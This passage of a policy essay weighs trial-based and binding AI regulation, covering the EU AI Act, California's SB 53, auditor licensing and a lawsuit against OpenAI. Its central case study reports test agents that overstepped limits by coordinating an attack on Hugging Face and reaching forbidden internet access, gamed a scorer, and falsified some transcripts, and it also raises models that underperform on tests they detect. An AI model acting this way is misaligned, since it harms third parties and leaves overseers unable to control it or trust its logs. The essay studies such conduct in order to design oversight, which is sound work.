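| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials alone can't show that. Engineers may have other good reasons to trust a design.

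The same arithmetic explains why nobody could prove self-driving cars safe before putting them on the road. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

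Testing a more ambitious claim takes far more driving. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test based on deaths would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. The equivalent test for injuries needs only 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

Ten years later, at the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver. The company said in June that it was adding more than 4 million a week, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million around July. But it drove those miles in commercial service, with paying passengers and software that kept changing, so the public took part in a test that was supposed to come before deployment.

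That was tolerable because one car crash kills few people, and the number of crashes grew slowly enough for regulators to step in. A society can't measure the rate of catastrophes this way. People would have to go 300 years without a disaster to conclude, from experience alone, that it happens no more than once a century.

Trials are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. A developer who sees a model break into a well-defended network once knows that it can, but a model that fails a thousand times might have failed because nobody gave it the right tools or enough time.

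### Adversaries and changing models

Unlike carmakers, AI developers can test a product three million times fairly cheaply. Large automated tests can therefore produce quite strong evidence about accidental failures in ordinary use, such as invented medical facts, provided that the test questions resemble those that users will ask and someone can check the answers.

The rule doesn't hold when somebody is trying to cause the failure. If a safeguard fails on one in a million possible requests, a developer who tries 100,000 at random will probably find no failures. An attacker studies the failures of similar models, adjusts a request that almost worked and tries again. Once a request succeeds, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and the failure rate for anyone who copies it may be close to 100%. Because the failure rate depends on who is making the requests, a trial can more usefully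 measure how much skill and time an attacker needs. A regulator therefore learns more from expert testers who try hard to defeat the safeguard than from a million random requests.

Updates cause a different problem, because the formula is based on repeated trials of the same product. If a developer replaces the model after 1,000 clean trials, the count for the new model starts again from zero unless there is good reason to think the old results still apply. This happens often, because major models are released faster than a regulator can finish a trial. The model's surroundings also change, and a model that is harmless on its own may become dangerous when a customer connects it to a bank account or to other agents.

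Simultaneous trials are also not necessarily independent. A thousand agents that can't communicate provide something like a thousand separate trials. But if they share what they find, one agent's discovery can change the behaviour of all the others, as OpenAI learned in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, which is the older, computing sense of a sandbox, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

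The best account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

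The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and began to divide up the work. They believed an automated scorer would check how they got their answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer did not check how they got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

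More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. The dangerous behaviour came from interaction between trials, so testing one agent at a time would have missed much of it. For the same reason, the agents' failures should not be counted as independent, and a clean run by a single agent should not be treated as evidence about a large group.

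The incident also bears on each of the five conditions:

- The limits on harm failed, because a test inside one company damaged another. The damage was fairly modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.
- The victim saw the harm before the tester did. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's security system raised the alarm on 19 July.
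- Attribution took several days. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.
- OpenAI could shut down the agents and lock away the main model, but it couldn't undo the intrusion. It began stopping the tests six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.
- The test differed from public use. About 95% of the agents in METR's data ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

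The last point is partly reassuring, since a public product would have had more protection. It also means that rules triggered by a product's release would have come too late.

Investigators can't entirely trust the record of the trial either. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. These falsifications were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But a regulator that relies on logs needs to know that the system under test can't alter them.

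METR's account also has limits. OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running one of the two models involved in the attack. METR acknowledges that these agents made errors, and can't rule out that they were deceptive. The public had less information at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short list at the end of July. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

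No regulator was supervising this test, so it isn't a direct failure of supervised trials. An outside supervisor might have insisted on stronger isolation or stopped the tests sooner, but it would have needed expertise and continuous access because the attack was over within days.

### The case for learning by trial

People who favour trials and frequent revision can fairly reply that fixed rules also fail under uncertainty. A legislature in 2024 could have required developers to isolate agents during dangerous tests, but OpenAI was already trying to do that. Officials couldn't have listed the weak points in advance, because OpenAI's engineers didn't know them. Kalra and Paddock drew a similar conclusion from their own figures. Since nobody could prove a self-driving car safe beforehand, they wanted rules that provided from the outset for pilot studies, scheduled reviews of the evidence and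 revisions based on it.

Waiting has downsides too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* points out that autonomous cars would also improve faster if they were more widely used. If AI can help doctors or find software flaws before criminals do, banning it causes harm that incident reports won't record.

Staged access limits exposure. A developer can give a model to a few expert testers, then to people who defend hospitals and banks, then to paying customers, and stop if something goes wrong. This gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Staged access is probably the most useful part of the approach for hosted models, but the developer has to make a real decision after each stage about whether to continue, rather than follow a launch date it has already announced.

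Developers can also learn a great deal from near misses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed some training runs, strengthened the isolation of its test systems and used much more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Other developers can use that finding straight away by giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

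But people have to recognise a near miss to learn from it. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw one agent using a message board and others getting forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance, and the tests resumed. METR has called for independent researchers to trace the causes of such incidents back to training, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. More capable agents might do more damage, or hide it better.

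### Resilience instead of prediction

The most ambitious argument for a flexible approach is that society should rely less on predicting which models will be dangerous and more on being able to withstand attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience "must become central". They treat alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, as only one of many defences, and they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

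Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting access depends on a single chokepoint, which could disappear if a discovery made training much cheaper. Models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay access only briefly unless governments also controlled what anyone may publish. Those controls would burden companies and ordinary users rather than the people who commit attacks.

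Their main precedent is cybersecurity. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker who gets advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

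The argument for resilience is strong when damage can be repaired. Better backups help a hospital recover from any attack, including one that nobody predicted. The argument is weaker for irreversible harm, since resilience cannot bring back people killed in a pandemic. If restrictions provide only a few months to prepare, many hospitals and power companies will not have time to replace a computer system. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and that the American government has done little so far.

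*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a "crucial complement" to limits on models, which seems more accurate than calling it a substitute. Adaptation can also make trials safer, because a release that would be reckless while a country's hospitals run unpatched software may be acceptable once they can withstand a cyberattack. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of a society's vulnerability and its ability to cope and adapt. A regulator could check indicators like these before allowing wider access.

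### Why staging works for medicines

Drug trials are an example of staged access in which the regulator controls each step. In the United States, a company normally begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then tries the drug on a few dozen people in Phase 1 to find a safe dose, on up to several hundred patients in Phase 2, and often on up to about 3,000 in Phase 3. The FDA can halt a trial, and the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

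The rule of 3/n applies here too, so a reaction seen in none of 3,000 patients could still affect one in 1,000. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval and can withdraw them. Uncertainty remains, but it counts against the company, because a drug with inconclusive results stays off the market.

In most countries, AI developers face the opposite default and need no approval. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's former policy lead Miles Brundage accused the company of moving further in this direction. He thought a new OpenAI post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Trials can do little under that standard, because their evidence about rare harms is almost never incontrovertible.

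The comparison with medicine has limits. Developers keep changing their models, whereas a drug's formula stays the same between trial phases. Drug trials also predict misuse poorly, as the history of opioid painkillers shows, and they take years, which would be a long delay for every model update. The part worth copying is the power to refuse approval, applied to the few models and uses that could do severe harm.

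### Which risks suit trials

Sorting AI risks by the five conditions gives roughly this picture:

| Risk | Bounded | Visible | Attributable | Reversible | Trial resembles use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or biased answers in one product | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Agent damages its user's files | Yes | Yes | Yes | With backups | Mostly |
| Criminals misuse a hosted model for fraud or hacking | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
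| Developer's own agents attack outsiders | Uncertain | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Criminals misuse a model with released weights | No | Poorly | Poorly | No | Poorly |
| Model helps someone make a biological weapon | No | Poorly | Poorly | No | No |

Ordinary supervised trials suit the first two risks. Staged access is reasonable for hosted models that criminals might misuse, if the developer watches for misuse and can cut users off. Tests of agents that could attack third parties need independently checked isolation and somebody with the authority to stop the tests at once.

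For the last two, regulators can't let the harm occur on a small scale and learn from it. Experts can still test parts of the problem by asking a model about harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, trying to defeat its safeguards, or rehearsing the response to an outbreak. These tests have to come before the developer publishes the weights. FAS's *Converging Risks* asks policymakers to consider whether evidence is likely to arrive before a risk is locked in, and for a published model that can help with a weapon, the decisive evidence might be an attack.

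Governments can also estimate the damage from an AI disaster before one happens. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The results would depend heavily on the scenarios, and they wouldn't show how likely the damage is. But insurers and officials would have to write down their assumptions, so others could challenge them before anyone released the model.

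## Which binding rules can be revised quickly?

A binding rule can be easy to update if the legislature sets the duty in a statute and lets someone else revise the details. The EU assigns the revisions to the European Commission and outside experts, while California leaves much of the work to AI companies.

| | Fixed in law | Open to revision | Who revises it, and how fast | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
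| EU AI Act | Duties to test models, reduce severe risks, report incidents and keep models secure | Code of practice; compute threshold | Experts convened by the AI Office (the first code took over nine months); the Commission (three to six months for objections) | Orders, removal from the market, fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents | The framework; legal definitions | The company, at any time; the legislature, by a new law | Up to $1 million per violation |
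| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | The framework; regulations | The company, at any time; a state office, probably in months | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Regulatory markets | Outcomes that companies must achieve | Methods of checking | Licensed private auditors, at any time | The auditor can lose its licence |

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

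The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires providers to test these models (including by attacking their safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models from theft. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much security is enough.

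The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is an example of co-regulation, in which the law imposes binding duties and a code or standard drafted with industry and others supplies the details. Independent experts started writing the code in September 2024 and published it in July 2025, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups.

The code's safety chapter covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. A company that signs has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit, and send the AI Office a report when it releases the model. The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay." A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other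 serious harm.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so. The code can therefore change without a new law, while those duties stay in force. Its main weakness is that each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the code while accepting quite different levels of risk.

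### A threshold that ages

The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learned from, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

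6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1 is therefore above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 that California uses.

Compute is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029 and 6 × 10^24 in 2030, below the EU's threshold. The threshold would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous any more, because companies would be training ordinary products with that much compute.

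The act gives the Commission two remedies. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period to six months. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. Designation should be the faster way to deal with one unexpectedly capable model.

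Delegated acts may save less time than expected. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a full legislative amendment that postponed other parts of the AI Act, and it was in force about eight months later. Such amendments can evidently move quickly when governments want them to, but companies and regulators can't count on that.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, based on figures in Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

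The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes this as a change from the previous year's cooperative approach. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so it saw both periods from the companies' side. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

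The attack on Hugging Face showed that information could still reach Europe late. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Stronger enforcement might not have helped much, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

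### California turns promises into duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. A developer with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which the EU partly exempts.

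The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the other main provisions. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The framework is the easiest part to revise, because the company writes it. If the company makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can therefore replace a useless test immediately, but it can also weaken a commitment and then comply with the weaker version. That is a real danger, since Zhu found that most changes to such frameworks had weakened or removed a commitment.

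Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can adopt them. A regulated company can therefore change its own rules faster than the state can change the law.

Critics also doubt that anyone will notice when a company breaks its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "disclosure of intentions".

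Whistleblowers may not fill the gap. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while building something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct.

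The case for SB 53 is that it produces evidence for better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's, because companies design their own safety practices while officials check what they disclose. This is close to agile governance, but it works only if officials receive the important facts.

### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

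According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The statute treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents could attack another company for days without meeting either test.

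Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Singer and colleagues still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

An agency with the power to define reportable incidents could have closed this gap in weeks, but legislators had mistakenly written the definition into the statute. A reporting duty should cover near misses from the start, because a false alarm only requires the company to fill out a form and officials to spend an hour reading it.

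### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and lacks SB 53's whistleblower provisions. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make regulations, so New York can update some details without a vote in the legislature.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). It adds an annual independent audit of each developer's safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The audit requirement answers the main criticism of SB 53.

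The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025, after opposition that included letters from the California Attorney General. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and in October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* still described all three states' laws as enacted. The institute, which usually favours light regulation, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast.

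Companies have a fair complaint about inconsistent state laws. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions of a frontier model, compliance will become much harder. A single federal law would solve that problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

### Licensing private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical division of labour called regulatory markets. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable rate of successful attacks on a safeguard. It licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve it, and requires every developer to hire one. The licensed organisations compete on price and quality and can change their methods whenever they like. The government inspects them and revokes the licence of any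 that let dangerous products through.

Private organisations can pay for scarce experts and update a test in days, but a developer might hire the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

There is good evidence that how auditors are paid matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Judgements about an AI model are harder to recheck than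 smokestack readings, but officials could copy random assignment and central payment without much difficulty.

California enacted two related laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A developer releasing one major model every two months would release about 14 before the registry has to open. Governor Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up SB 813, according to Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored the law, and published a plan for putting the new laws into effect two months later.

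These laws fall well short of a regulatory market. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the verification scheme as voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would make every developer buy the service. The laws also define audits that assess a company's internal controls and processes, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures without finding out whether the model was safe.

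The software industry's trade association opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported the laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability law can deal with new technology without being revised, because standards such as "unfair" already cover conduct that no legislator imagined. California is testing this in a lawsuit that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

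The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but withheld the details. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

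OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company has cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Other states had already sued OpenAI, including eight in one day in October, but those suits mostly treat the incidents as deception of ChatGPT users. California's suit treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as victims, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026). If California's theory succeeds, people who never used a company's product could get protection from its experiments without a new statute.

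California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The penalty would be much larger if the court counted every user who read a misleading statement. The order to change practices is the more important request.

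The main problem with liability is that it is slow. Californian cities and counties began a public nuisance case against lead paint manufacturers in 2000 and settled it in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state must first persuade the judge that it will probably win. Liability also can't fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. It does give companies a reason to take care where no specific rule applies, but an agency can't use it to stop a dangerous test the same day.

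### A rule for agents that attack outsiders

The design below combines these approaches to address one severe risk, which is that a developer's AI agents break into other people's computer systems. Its numbers are proposals for debate.

| Part | Rule | Legal form | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Developers must keep their agents out of systems they have no permission to enter, during testing and internal deployment as well as public use | **Statute** | Legislature |
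| Trigger | With safeguards off, the model breaks into any of ten realistic practice networks without human help. A model trained with over 10^25 operations counts as dangerous until tested | **Regulation** | Agency, with 30 days' notice |
| Test | Before a large experiment, independent testers try to get groups of agents out of the isolated environment | **Statute** for the test and access; guidance for methods | Agency and outside experts, at any time |
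| Report | 72 hours for a break-in; 15 days for a failed attempt or an escape from isolation | **Statute**, with penalties for silence | Legislature; agency can add types of incident |
| Stop power | The agency can halt an experiment or a model's use at once for 14 days; a longer halt needs a court's approval | **Statute** | Legislature |
| Review date | The agency reviews the trigger and test methods every six months and publishes its reasons | **Statute** | Legislature |

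The guidance can remain non-binding because there are many ways to isolate an agent, and a developer that invents a better one should be free to use it. The guidance could cover practice networks, ways of grouping the agents, and examples of good monitoring. The agency could rewrite it after every serious incident.

The other parts need legal force because a company has the strongest reason to refuse when the facts are worst. The penalty for failing to report must also be direct, because indirect penalties like those in Japan's draft have no effect until officials know what to ask about.

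In 2026, the 15-day rule would have given officials a report by mid-June on the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw in late May, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. They might have missed the signs' significance, as OpenAI's managers did, but someone outside the company would have had a chance to ask questions. In the Australian Medicare case, a 72-hour limit would have brought OpenAI's report forward by at least 26 days.

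The stop power would have been less useful against the attack itself, which lasted about two and a half days, because a fast attack might be over by the time officials learned of it. The developer should therefore also have to name someone to watch each large experiment who can shut it down without asking a manager, much as Japan requires a supervisor for its driverless services.

### What could go wrong with it

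The rule would slow developers down. If the independent test takes two weeks and a company releases a major model every two months, testing could occupy almost a quarter of each cycle. The agency could reduce the delay by accepting earlier results when neither the isolation system nor the agents' abilities have changed much. Most small companies would never reach the trigger, but one that did would have far less money to cover the same costs, so a public fund might have to pay for its tests.

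Capability tests also become outdated. A practice network that is realistic this year may be easy to defend next year. A model that detects the test may also perform below its ability. A second trigger based on compute provides some protection, because a model can't conceal how much hardware its developer used. Neither trigger would reliably catch a small, efficient model that deliberately fails the test.

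The agency may also struggle to hire people able to do this work. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission about their single contact points for AI enforcement, which were due in August 2025. Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise, as long as the agency assigned and paid them and recovered the money from developers. The agency would still need enough specialists of its own to recognise a bad audit.

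An agency could also misuse the power to stop a model, for example to punish a company that had angered the government. The 14-day limit and the court's role reduce this risk, but they also mean the company could resume a dangerous experiment if the agency can't assemble its evidence in time.

Rules are hardest to enforce against foreign companies. A country can bar a company's products from its market, which is a serious threat if the market is large. But it can do little about a developer that sells nothing there, or about copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An experiment in San Francisco can damage a computer in Canberra, so governments would need to agree to share reports of such incidents immediately. Otherwise the victim's government would depend on the developer to notify the right office.
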